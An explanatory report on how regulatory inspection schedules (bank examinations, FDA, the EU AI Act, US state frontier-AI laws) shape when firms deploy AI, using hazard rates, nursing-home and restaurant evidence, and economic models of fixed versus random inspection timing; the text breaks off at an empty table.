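# How Inspection Schedules Shape When and How AI Is Deployed

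## Inspection schedules and the AI systems they cover

An inspection schedule is the rule or habit a public authority uses to decide when to check the firms it supervises. Bank supervisors, drug regulators, nursing-home inspectors and environmental agencies have used such schedules for decades. Some of these schedules now cover AI, because banks use it to help decide who gets a loan and manufacturers build it into medical devices. A few newer laws and agreements also set dates for checking the companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

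Firms can often estimate when their next inspection will come and plan around it. They might use the expected date to decide when to deploy an AI system, how cautiously to run it in the weeks before the inspection, or what to record about it.

### What an inspection is, and what it is for

An inspection is a check of a firm by an outside authority at a particular time. Bankers call it an examination and call the people who carry it out examiners. Examiners ask for records, interview staff, test a sample of loans or transactions, and write up findings that the firm has to answer.

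In an inspection, the authority chooses the date and checks the firm itself. Other forms of oversight differ mainly in who does the checking and who sets the date. With a licence, the authority checks the firm before it starts an activity, and the firm sets the timing by applying. An audit is a check by an independent party that the firm or the law appoints, and it ends in a written opinion. The auditor normally agrees the dates with the firm, which usually also pays for the audit. In a self-report, the firm describes its own conduct, either on a date set by law or after an event such as an accident, and nobody outside the firm has verified the account when it arrives.

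In practice these overlap. Examiners read audit reports before they decide where to look, and licences often require their holders to report. But the differences matter for AI because US states now mostly require AI developers to self-report, and the state law that goes furthest also requires an audit.

Supervisors inspect firms to learn their condition and to deter misconduct between visits. A schedule can serve one purpose well and the other badly. Examiners who come in the first week of every March get a sound annual picture of a bank's capital and staffing, but they barely discourage a shortcut that the bank takes in April and drops in January. Visits on random days make the shortcut riskier, but examiners may find the right people on holiday and the files not ready for review.

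Examiners' findings also go out of date sooner when they concern AI. If examiners visit a bank in March, its mortgage book will look much the same in October, but its customer-service assistant may run on a different underlying model because the vendor replaced the old one in June.

### A lender and its next examination

A firm's inspection cycle is the usual time between its routine inspections. Suppose a lender was last inspected in March 2026 and expects its next inspection in March 2027. In October 2026 its engineers finish an AI model that decides credit-card applications, and the lender has to choose a release date, the day it puts the model into use.

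If it releases the model in November, the examiners who arrive in March can sample refusals, complaints and error logs from four months of live decisions. If it waits until April, the examiners see a project plan and some test results in March, and the model then decides applications for eleven months before the next full examination, or seventeen months on an 18-month cycle.

The lender may have innocent reasons to wait. It may want to finish testing, or it may lack the staff to launch a product and host examiners in the same quarter. By waiting, it forgoes five months of whatever the model would have earned, and if the new model is more accurate than the old one, applicants continue to get worse decisions in the meantime. The April release looks the same from outside whatever the motive, so a supervisor needs to examine more than one release to tell whether the lender is gaming the schedule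 or being prudent.

### The schedules that reach AI in December 2026

In this example, the lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system. Some of the schedules below bind deployers and others bind developers.

| Schedule | Interval | Notice | Who checks | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examinations | At least every 12 months, or every 18 for well-rated banks under $6 billion in assets | No period in the interval rule; a request for documents usually comes first | Federal and state bank examiners | The whole bank, including the AI it relies on |
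| FDA inspections | No fixed interval; the agency ranks sites by risk | Differs by product and country | FDA investigators | Production and quality records, including those for AI-based medical devices |
| EU AI Act: assessment bodies | "Periodic"; the Act gives no number of months | No period in the Act | Independent bodies that a national authority has approved | The provider's quality management system |
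| EU AI Act: Commission | None; the Commission decides case by case, since 2 August 2026 | A request for access gives reasons and a deadline | The Commission or experts it appoints | General-purpose AI models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly; the duty starts on 1 January 2028 | No surprise, since the developer hires the auditor | Independent auditor | A large developer's compliance with the law |
| New York RAISE Act | No routine inspection; incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Does not arise | The developer, reporting on itself | Safety framework and incidents |
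| California SB 53 | No routine inspection; risk summaries every three months by default, incident reports within 15 days, since 1 January 2026 | Does not arise | The developer, reporting on itself | Safety framework, risk assessments and incidents |
| White House Accord | None yet; companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | No surprise, since the company hires the auditor | Outside auditor | Internal controls; minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |

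Only the bank examination has both a fixed maximum gap between inspections and an authority that inspects in person. This is one reason evidence from banking is so useful for designing an AI inspection schedule.

**Banks.** The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and must examine each of them fully, on site, at least once every 12 months. Its regulation *Frequency of examination of national banks and Federal savings associations* allows an interval of 18 months if the bank is small and well capitalised and earned one of the top two grades at its last examination, both overall and for its management. The bank must also face no formal enforcement order, and nobody may have acquired control of it in the preceding 12 months. Under the same regulation, the OCC may examine any bank more often if it thinks this is necessary.

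Congress has raised the asset limit for "small" banks three times in about a decade. A law passed in late 2015 doubled it from $500 million to $1 billion. That change would move an estimated 611 institutions to the longer examination cycle, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle for Small Banks* (2016). Congress raised the limit to $3 billion in 2018, and the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act doubled it to $6 billion. The act became law on 11 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ROAD to Housing Act of 2025*. On 10 September, the federal agencies announced the matching rule, which takes effect when published in the Federal Register.

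The agencies have defended the longer gap on grounds of solvency. The ABA Banking Journal (2018) reported that they believed giving banks more time between examinations "should not appreciably increase their risk of financial deterioration or failure". They may well be right about failure, but a bank can be in excellent financial health while its new underwriting model turns down the wrong people. The agencies stressed in the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) that they still monitor banks off-site between visits. However, this monitoring relies heavily on banks' quarterly financial reports, where a faulty model may take a long time to show up.

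The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had to inspect domestic drug and device plants every two years. Congress replaced that schedule with one based on risk, for drugs in 2012 and for devices in 2017. An FDA inspection can cover AI software that is itself a medical device, or AI tools that a plant uses to make or test its products.

The European Union's AI Act relies on assessors called notified bodies for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. A notified body approves the provider's quality management system and then audits it periodically. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the economics consultancy CRA, notes that AI for judging individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk. But the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity without a notified body, so few credit models will undergo these audits.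 CRA also reports that EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to delay the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027.

The Commission's powers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluations follow no regular cycle that a provider could learn, but a provider can anticipate what might trigger one. The Act allows an evaluation when documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk.

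California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois provisions on audits. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In Illinois, developers must send these reports to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's law requires risk summaries every three months but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing.

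Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must retain an independent third party every year to check its compliance. This adds an outside check but does not give the state an inspector. The developer engages the auditor, so it will know well in advance when the work begins and have time to prepare. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

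The Illinois law ties one duty to deployment rather than to a set date. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer cannot avoid this duty by rescheduling the release, though it can argue that a modification was not substantial. None of the three state laws covers the lender and its credit model, because they bind the developers of frontier models and not the businesses that use them.

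The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will be choosing auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

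### The 2026 guidance on bank models

A bank examination covers the whole bank, and how examiners treat AI depends on their guidance. For fifteen years the main document was SR 11-7, an April 2011 Federal Reserve letter on model risk management. Model risk management is a bank's process for inventorying, testing and controlling the models it relies on, such as those that score borrowers or estimate losses. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also retired a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

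The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the substance of SR 11-7. Banks should still validate their models, which means having people with enough expertise and independence test whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. They should still monitor models in use, keep an inventory and understand what they buy from vendors. The timing is looser, however. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no minimum, and the frequency of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on what the model may decide.

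The new guidance is also more lenient. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act on a violation of law or on unsafe practice that stems from poor control of models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Every bank that qualifies for the 18-month cycle is far below that line, so the agencies think the guidance is least relevant to most of the banks with the longest gaps between examinations. They make an exception for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, which could include a small lender that uses a complex model to make its credit decisions.

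A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions) from the guidance, on the ground that they are novel and changing fast. Other AI models are still covered. SR 26-2 therefore applies if the lender uses a conventional statistical credit model trained on repayment records, but not if it has a language model read the same applicant's bank statements and recommend a decision on the same loan. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because agentic systems often contain traditional models, as CRA point out.

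Under the same footnote, banks should still use their general risk-management practices to determine what controls the excluded systems need. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, took the same position at a public meeting on 1 May. The agencies also said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the bulletin issuing the OCC's version of the guidance (OCC, 2026).

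### What examiners ask anyway

Bank examiners are already asking about AI, without waiting for new guidance. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a June Reuters story in The Daily Record, cites three people familiar with the matter. They said OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun using routine examinations to have banks map their use of AI in higher-risk areas: lending, customer identity checks, and sanctions screening. Examiners asked whether a bank could shut a system down with a "kill switch", who had the authority to do so, and whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, and one of the three people said banks had to explain how they would leave a vendor after a safety breach. According to one source, AI now comes up in every bank examination.

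*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October US regulators had turned to asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they had AI agents working in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both this account and the June story rely on anonymous sources, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve did not comment on the June story. Both accounts are consistent with what the OCC then put in writing.

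The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests grading a system by what could happen if it failed, how much it may do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use and privacy to testing and internal audit. It creates no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. Under the framework, a bank would assess each use of AI before deployment and again when something material changes, while examiners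 would still visit on a calendar schedule.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had also released the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Publishing the questions is fair to banks and probably improves their controls, since a small bank may never have thought about a kill switch until it saw the question. It also lets a bank prepare its answers, because the bank can know the likely contents of an examination and its approximate month.

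Between or alongside full examinations, supervisors run narrower ones on a single subject. They have wide discretion over these, so the legal interval only partly tells a bank when examiners will come. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks in May 2026. Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, had exposed weaknesses in banks' defences, and the agencies wanted to give the banks time to repair them. This made sense because the staff who fix the systems often also answer the examiners. But the banks knew that the pause reduced outside scrutiny of a risk just after that risk had grown.

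In the same month, Price (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had issued new principles telling staff to halt most "horizontal reviews" of large banks, in which examiners look at the same issue across a group of similar lenders at once. Banks had long complained that these reviews amounted to fishing expeditions. The reviews are particularly useful for AI because many banks buy from the same few vendors. If examiners find a fault in a vendor's credit model at one large bank, they would now ordinarily look for it at the others only when those banks are next examined, unless the Federal Reserve's leadership judges a horizontal review critically necessary.

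## Measuring how predictable a schedule is

The inspection hazard is the chance that a firm's next inspection happens in a given week, if it hasn't happened already. A lender that expects examiners in March is making a rough guess at this chance, which its supervisor can calculate from past inspection dates. A schedule is predictable when the hazard stays near zero for months and then climbs, because a firm that knows when inspectors last came can estimate fairly well when they will return. If the hazard is the same every week, the time since the last inspection doesn't help the firm predict the next one.

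### Calculating the hazard from past dates

The calculation starts with a list of gaps, each running from one routine inspection of a firm to the next. For each week w, the supervisor counts the gaps that ended in that week, n(w), and the gaps that were still open when the week began, S(w). The hazard is then

h(w) = n(w) / S(w)

Suppose a supervisor has records of 200 gaps, and ten of them ended in each week from week 41 to week 60. No gap ended earlier, so the hazard is zero until week 41. In that week, ten of the 200 open gaps end, which gives a hazard of 5%. By week 51, only 100 gaps are open, so ten inspections give a hazard of 10%.

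The average gap in this example is 50.5 weeks. The supervisor could keep that average, and so the same workload, by giving every firm a constant hazard of 1 in 50.5, or about 2% a week.

| Weeks since last inspection | Gaps still open | Hazard if gaps last 41 to 60 weeks | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 200 | 0% | 2% |
| 41 | 200 | 5% | 2% |
| 51 | 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 56 | 50 | 20% | 2% |
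| 60 | 10 | 100% | 2% |

Suppose the lender releases its credit model at the end of week 5. If gaps last 41 to 60 weeks, the model runs for 35 weeks with no chance of inspection. Under the constant hazard of 2% a week, the chance of an inspection during those 35 weeks is about 50% (1 − 0.98^35). If the lender instead releases the model at the end of week 40, an inspection within 20 weeks is certain on the 41-to-60-week schedule but has only a one-in-three chance under the constant hazard.

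This calculation doesn't depend on advance notice. Even if inspectors arrive unannounced, the lender still knows that it has 35 weeks without an inspection. US nursing homes are the standard example. State inspectors must visit them unannounced, and the law allows the visit anywhere from nine to fifteen months after the last one. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patient group, complains that most state agencies still come at about the same time each year.

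The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed this problem for decades. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* (2003) reported that about a third of recent inspections had predictable timing, and warned that homes could use this to conceal problems. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reported a measure that supervisors can easily compute, the share of homes inspected within 15 days of the anniversary of their last inspection. This measure correctly ranks the 41-to-60-week schedule, at about 22%, as more predictable than the constant hazard, at about 3%. But the 22% doesn't reflect that the schedule gives every firm 40 weeks with no risk of inspection, so the full hazard is also worth calculating.

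One easy mistake is to leave out unfinished gaps. A firm last inspected 30 weeks ago has no completed gap yet, but it belongs in S(w) for weeks 1 to 30. In a young programme, dropping such firms removes mostly long gaps and makes the hazard look higher than it is.

The other mistake is to pool firms that are inspected at different intervals. If inspectors visited one firm every 41 weeks, another every 42, and so on up to 60, the pooled hazard could look the same as the one in the table, even though each firm could predict the exact week of its next inspection. A supervisor can check for this by calculating the hazard separately for each region or size of firm, and by comparing each gap with the same firm's previous gap.

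### How regulators compare

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, calculated monthly hazards for nine US inspection programmes. In all nine, the time since the last inspection was highly informative about whether the next was close, but the level of the hazard varied greatly. The scales on their plots run up to 60% a month for nursing homes, 30% for mines and 15% for New York City restaurants. For the four FDA programmes, they run up to 10% for biologics (such as vaccines), 5% for tobacco, 2% for drugs and 2% for food and cosmetics.

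A nursing home that has gone a year without an inspection has good reason to expect one soon, while a drug plant at the same point has at most about a 2% chance of one in the coming month. Much of this difference comes from how rarely the FDA visits. In the food programme, for example, the law requires an inspection of high-risk domestic facilities only once every three years, according to FDA's *Inspections to Protect the Food Supply*. A site with a steady hazard of 2% a month has nearly an 80% chance of going a whole year without an inspection. A supervisor that wants to be unpredictable should not achieve it by inspecting so rarely.

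A low hazard can also vary a lot from month to month. The drug hazards are between about 0.5% and 2%, so an inspection could be up to four times as likely in one month as in another. The FDA figures cover 2009 to 2024, so for drugs they combine years before and after the switch to risk-based scheduling. They also pool plants that the agency ranks very differently. A plant that knows its own risk ranking may be able to predict its next inspection much better than the pooled figures suggest.

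### What nursing homes do between inspections

Predictability matters only if firms act on it, which is hard to observe because supervisors usually see a firm's conduct only during inspections. Satellite readings have solved this problem for air pollution, and payroll records have solved it for nursing homes.

Gandhi and colleagues matched inspection dates to daily payroll files from 15,715 homes for 2017 to 2019. They also used clinical assessments and Medicare death records covering 16.9 million stays from 2013 to 2019. The gaps between inspections averaged 54.4 weeks, and 74% lasted between 40 and 60 weeks. The hazard was low until about week 35 and then rose steeply, much as in the lender's example.

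The researchers combined nine inputs into an index of effort. Most measured staffing, such as total hours per resident, registered nurses' hours and weekend hours. The index also included the share of residents who were not on antipsychotic drugs, which homes can use as a chemical restraint. The researchers then compared each home with itself at different points in its inspection cycle.

Effort jumps in the week of the inspection. For about 20 weeks afterwards, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its violations, effort declines but remains somewhat high. It then stays at its lowest level until the hazard starts to rise, and climbs gradually until the next inspection. Homes in states with shorter cycles raise their effort more as the next inspection approaches, which is good evidence that they are responding to the hazard and not to something else that happens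 once a year.

Gandhi and colleagues found evidence that homes are not tipped off about inspection dates. Using start dates obtained through a freedom of information request, they found that staffing rose once inspectors had arrived, but not in the three weeks before. Homes also did slightly worse when inspectors came earlier than usual. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are more cautious. Inspectors have to record when an inspection ends but not when it starts, and the start dates they do record are unreliable. Homes also often set rosters in advance, so extra staff on the first day could mean that somebody expected the visit. These problems weaken the evidence against tip-offs, but a leaked date could hardly explain an increase in effort that begins months ahead.

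Chen and Dillender also document window dressing during the inspection itself. On the peak day, nurses at an average home worked about ten more hours in total than usual. Admissions fell by 9% and temporary discharges rose by 4%, which left more staff for each remaining resident. Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspectors finished. The inspection ratings still ranked homes roughly in order of quality. Staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points.

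The slower cycle in effort matters more for residents because it lasts most of the year. Gandhi and colleagues found that residents were more likely to die within four weeks during the low-effort part of the cycle. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Effort differs by only about 0.15 standard deviations between mid-cycle and the weeks of highest risk, which implies a difference in mortality of less than 1%. The effect on any one resident is small, but more than a million people live in these homes.

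The deaths seem to result from what the homes do, rather than from homes admitting healthier people when they expect inspectors. The researchers predicted each resident's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission, and this prediction barely changed over the cycle. They got a similar result when they ignored which home a patient chose and used only how recently inspectors had visited nearby homes. The index also reflects everything else that changes along with staffing, including supervision and attention to care protocols, so the 5.4% is not the effect of nurse hours alone.

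### Why spreading the risk can raise effort

A supervisor that switches to a constant hazard makes the same number of visits, so the average weekly risk stays the same. Average effort can still rise, because effort is concave in risk. Gandhi and colleagues found that going from no risk to a small risk raises effort a good deal, and each further increase adds less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a home makes no extra effort when there is no risk of inspection, 4 units of effort at a weekly risk of 2%, and 10 units at 10%. If the supervisor concentrates the risk, with four weeks at zero and one at 10%, the home makes 10 units of effort over the five weeks. If the supervisor spreads the risk evenly at 2% a week, it makes 20. If effort instead rose in proportion to risk, with 2 units at 2% and 10 units at 10%, both schedules would produce 10 units. If effort rose more steeply as risk increased,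 spreading the risk would reduce total effort.

It makes sense for the curve to flatten, because overtime and agency staff cost more than ordinary shifts, and the third extra nurse probably prevents fewer violations than the first.

No state has tried a constant hazard, so Gandhi and colleagues had to simulate one. In their model, a home chooses its effort each week. The cost of effort rises faster than the effort itself, and sudden changes in staffing add to the cost. An inspection then arrives with probability h(w). If it does, the home's result depends 75% on that week's effort and 25% on the accumulated effort of earlier weeks. If not, the home moves on to the next week, which has its own hazard. The researchers found the costs that best reproduced the observed effort, then replaced h(w) with other schedules and calculated how much effort homes would choose.

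| Schedule, with the same number of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |

The constant hazard saves 92 more lives a year than the current timing, a 10% gain that is about what the government would get by inspecting 10% more often. Extra inspections also save more lives when firms cannot predict them. In the simulations, the number of additional lives saved by raising the frequency was 50% higher under a constant hazard than under the current timing.

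The drawback of random timing is that the regulator knows less about each home. Some homes go a long time without an inspection (at a 2% chance per week, about one gap in eight would exceed two years), and old findings are a poor guide to current quality. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the regulator loses 2.7% of its information, a drop from 56.3% to 54.8%.

That figure understates the loss. The model assumes that the regulator already knows the permanent part of each home's quality, which alone accounts for 46.7 points. Only the remaining 9.6 points come from recent inspections, and under a constant hazard they fall to 8.1, a loss of about 16%. This matters for AI because a supervisor has no long record of a new system.

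The hazard and the cycles in effort and deaths are all in the data, but the 92 lives are an estimate that depends on the assumed shape of the costs, on homes noticing and believing the new schedule, and on the link between effort and survival staying the same when the whole pattern of effort changes. Even the observed concave curve needs some interpretation. A home that hires in week 35 because of the risk in week 45 shows high effort at low risk, and a home that cannot hire fast enough in week 50 shows too little effort at high risk. Both would bend the curve even if effort rose in proportion to risk when risk was steady. The model allows for planning ahead and slow adjustment, which is a good reason to prefer it to reading the answer off the curve.

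The researchers re-estimated the model for states with fast and slow cycles and for California alone, with consistent results. But the estimated gain changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), put it at 12.2% of 850.6 lives, or about 104 lives, which is outside the newer version's 95% confidence interval of 88 to 96 additional lives. The direction of the effect is believable, and the fixed-date result points the same way, but the 10% figure is too uncertain to treat as exact when planning.

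### When firms learn that an inspector is nearby

A weekly hazard assumes that a firm knows only how long it has been since its last inspection. On the day of an inspection, firms sometimes know more. The economist Matthew Makofske has studied restaurants that share a building, such as a casino or a shopping mall, where an inspector often checks several in one visit. The first restaurant is surprised, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building and have some time to clean up.

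Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared inspections of the same 1,913 food businesses in Los Angeles County on different days. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious ones, when a business had the only inspection in its building that day than when other businesses there were also inspected. The county recorded dates but not times, so the comparison days include some businesses that were inspected first and had no warning either. The true effect is therefore probably larger.

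Las Vegas records when each inspection starts, so *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) could identify which restaurant was inspected first in a visit, using data on 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. A restaurant received 21% more penalty points when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later in a visit, and 31% more citations for critical violations, which bear directly on illness or injury. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can fix quickly, as one would expect if warning is the cause. This pattern is harder to explain by inspectors getting tired during a visit.

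Some kitchens had a stronger form of warning during the pandemic. From May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at prearranged times, while most other kitchens still had surprise visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) tracked five violations that inspectors test for in both formats. Video inspections found 53% fewer of them, and the drop reversed completely at the next on-site visit. The video format may explain some of the drop, since a camera shows only what someone points it at. But total violations at that on-site visit were 28% higher than before the change, which suggests that the kitchens had become less careful as well as better at hiding violations.

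For AI, the lesson from Las Vegas is to ask what a deployer could change in an hour. A lender that heard examiners were asking about credit models could quickly send more of its model's decisions to human reviewers or switch off a feature, but it could not retrain the model or rebuild its error logs in that time. Banks that use the same vendor are much like restaurants in the same casino, because once examiners question one bank, the vendor can alert the others.

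### Data an AI supervisor would need

Calculating the hazard requires only a well-kept inspection log. For each inspection, the log should give the firm, the start and end times, the date of any notice, and the reason for the visit. It should separate routine inspections from those that follow a complaint or an incident, since mixing them makes a regular schedule look irregular. The log should also record whether the inspectors examined any AI system. A bank examined every year may go three years before anyone looks at its credit model, in which case the hazard for the model is much lower than the bank's overall hazard.

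To repeat the rest of the nursing home study, the supervisor would need a measure of effort that continues between inspections and isn't produced for the inspectors. Payroll records worked well because homes keep them to pay staff. The nearest equivalents for a lender are the hours staff spend reviewing the model's decisions, the share of decisions they overturn, the time they take to deal with monitoring alerts, and system logs of every change to the model or its settings. The supervisor would also need an outcome the lender doesn't control, such as complaints to a public body. Finally, it would need facts about applicants from before they applied, so that it doesn't mistake a change in who applies for a change in the model.

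A nursing home can raise its staffing for a few weeks and then cut it again, so inspectors may never see the low point. By contrast, a model that a lender releases in week 5 will usually still be running when inspectors arrive in week 45. They can examine it then, but it will already have made forty weeks of decisions. The simulated gain for nursing homes therefore can't simply be carried over to releases, but the hazard calculation can.

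The number of firms is a harder limit. The payroll analysis drew on 40,654 inspection cycles and needed about that many to detect such a small swing in effort. A supervisor that inspects ten frontier developers once a year would have about fifty completed gaps after five years. If those gaps were spread over twenty different weeks, each week's hazard would be estimated from two or three inspections. Grouping the weeks into months would give a usable estimate of how predictable the schedule is, but fifty gaps are far too few to show whether developers' conduct varies with it. Bank supervisors have a much better chance of finding out because they have thousands of banks and decades of examination dates.

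## Choosing between fixed and random inspection dates

Random timing did better than fixed dates in the nursing-home simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, but economists have found conditions in which a supervisor should inspect on fixed dates. The choice depends on how heavy the penalty is, whether the supervisor mainly wants information or effort, what kind of work it is checking, and whether firms believe it will inspect as planned.

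The better choice between fixed and random dates may also differ between a lender's two safety tasks for a new credit model. Before release, the lender has to complete safety tests, which might include checking whether the model wrongly refuses some groups of applicants more often than others. After release, it has to maintain safeguards, for example by paying staff to review borderline decisions.

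### How the size of the penalty matters

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found that when detection is costly, police should announce where they are checking for speeding, and that otherwise they should keep the locations secret. The same reasoning applies to inspection dates.

Suppose the lender can save $100,000 a month by cutting the staff who review its model's decisions. The supervisor can afford one inspection a year on average, and inspectors see only what the lender is doing that month. If each month carries a one-in-twelve chance of inspection, a $1.5 million penalty costs a violator $125,000 a month on average. This is more than the lender would save, so the lender complies all year. If inspectors always come in March, the lender complies in March and does without the review staff for the other eleven months.

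With a $600,000 penalty, the random schedule costs a violator only $50,000 a month on average, less than the $100,000 the lender saves by violating. The lender therefore breaks the rules all year and pays the penalty when inspectors catch it. If it knows the inspection will be in March, it complies that month, because a certain $600,000 penalty outweighs the $100,000 saving.

In this second case, the supervisor can do better than either schedule by announcing a limited period of higher inspection risk. If it announces a five-month period with a one-in-five chance of inspection each month, the $600,000 penalty costs a violator an average of $120,000 a month, so the lender complies for all five months.

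| Penalty | Compliance with a 1-in-12 chance every month | Compliance with one known month | Compliance with five known months at a 1-in-5 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 12 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| $600,000 | 0 months | 1 month | 5 months |

In general, the supervisor should spread its inspections over as many months as it can while keeping the chance of inspection in each of those months, multiplied by the penalty, above the saving. The lender has to know which months carry the higher risk, or it will again assume a one-in-twelve chance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) similarly showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that intermittent periods of especially high surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

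The supervisor also has to make a new random draw each month. If it promised exactly one inspection per calendar year, a lender that had its inspection in February could cut corners until January.

These figures assume that inspectors catch every violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, which gives a 32% chance of catching any given fault. At that rate, the $1.5 million penalty costs a violator $40,000 a month under random timing, and the lender stops complying. The penalty would have to exceed $3.75 million to restore compliance. Inspectors who often miss faults in AI systems should therefore improve their tests before they rely on random timing.

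The low-penalty case may be the realistic one for bank supervisors, because neither the 2026 guidance on models nor the OCC's AI framework is enforceable by itself. In that case, concentrating inspections in an announced period will probably achieve more than spreading the same number over the year.

Lazear also applied his argument to the content of school tests. He concluded that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult and set a vaguer standard for more able students. By analogy, the published questions that state bank examiners ask about AI suit a small bank with few specialists better than a large one.

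The example applies much better to safeguards than to tests. A lender can bring back its reviewers for a March inspection and cut them again in April, but it cannot easily hide from inspectors that it skipped a test the previous November. When inspections reveal past conduct, a known date can influence what a firm does long before that date.

### Inspecting for information or for effort

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random moments, and effort makes high quality more likely. Because quality tends to last, an inspection partly reflects earlier effort. The firm faces no fines, but the public learns the result of each inspection, and the firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high.

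If the supervisor only wants information, fixed inspection dates are best. Just after an inspection, the supervisor knows the firm's quality and would learn little from another. Its uncertainty then grows, and it should inspect again once the information is worth the cost.

If the supervisor mainly wants effort, the cheapest schedule is a constant hazard. The firm makes full effort only if, at every moment, the next inspection is likely to come soon enough:

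E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ

Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort. E[ ] means the average over possible inspection dates. The left side is larger when an inspection is near, because today's effort is then more likely to affect the result.

On a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection and grows until the next one. The supervisor therefore has to space inspections closely enough to motivate the firm on the day after an inspection, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the cycle. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate can keep the incentive exactly at the required level throughout.

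One of the paper's numerical illustrations uses r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2. If time is in years, the formulas give the following schedules, each just enough to motivate full effort.

| Schedule | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|
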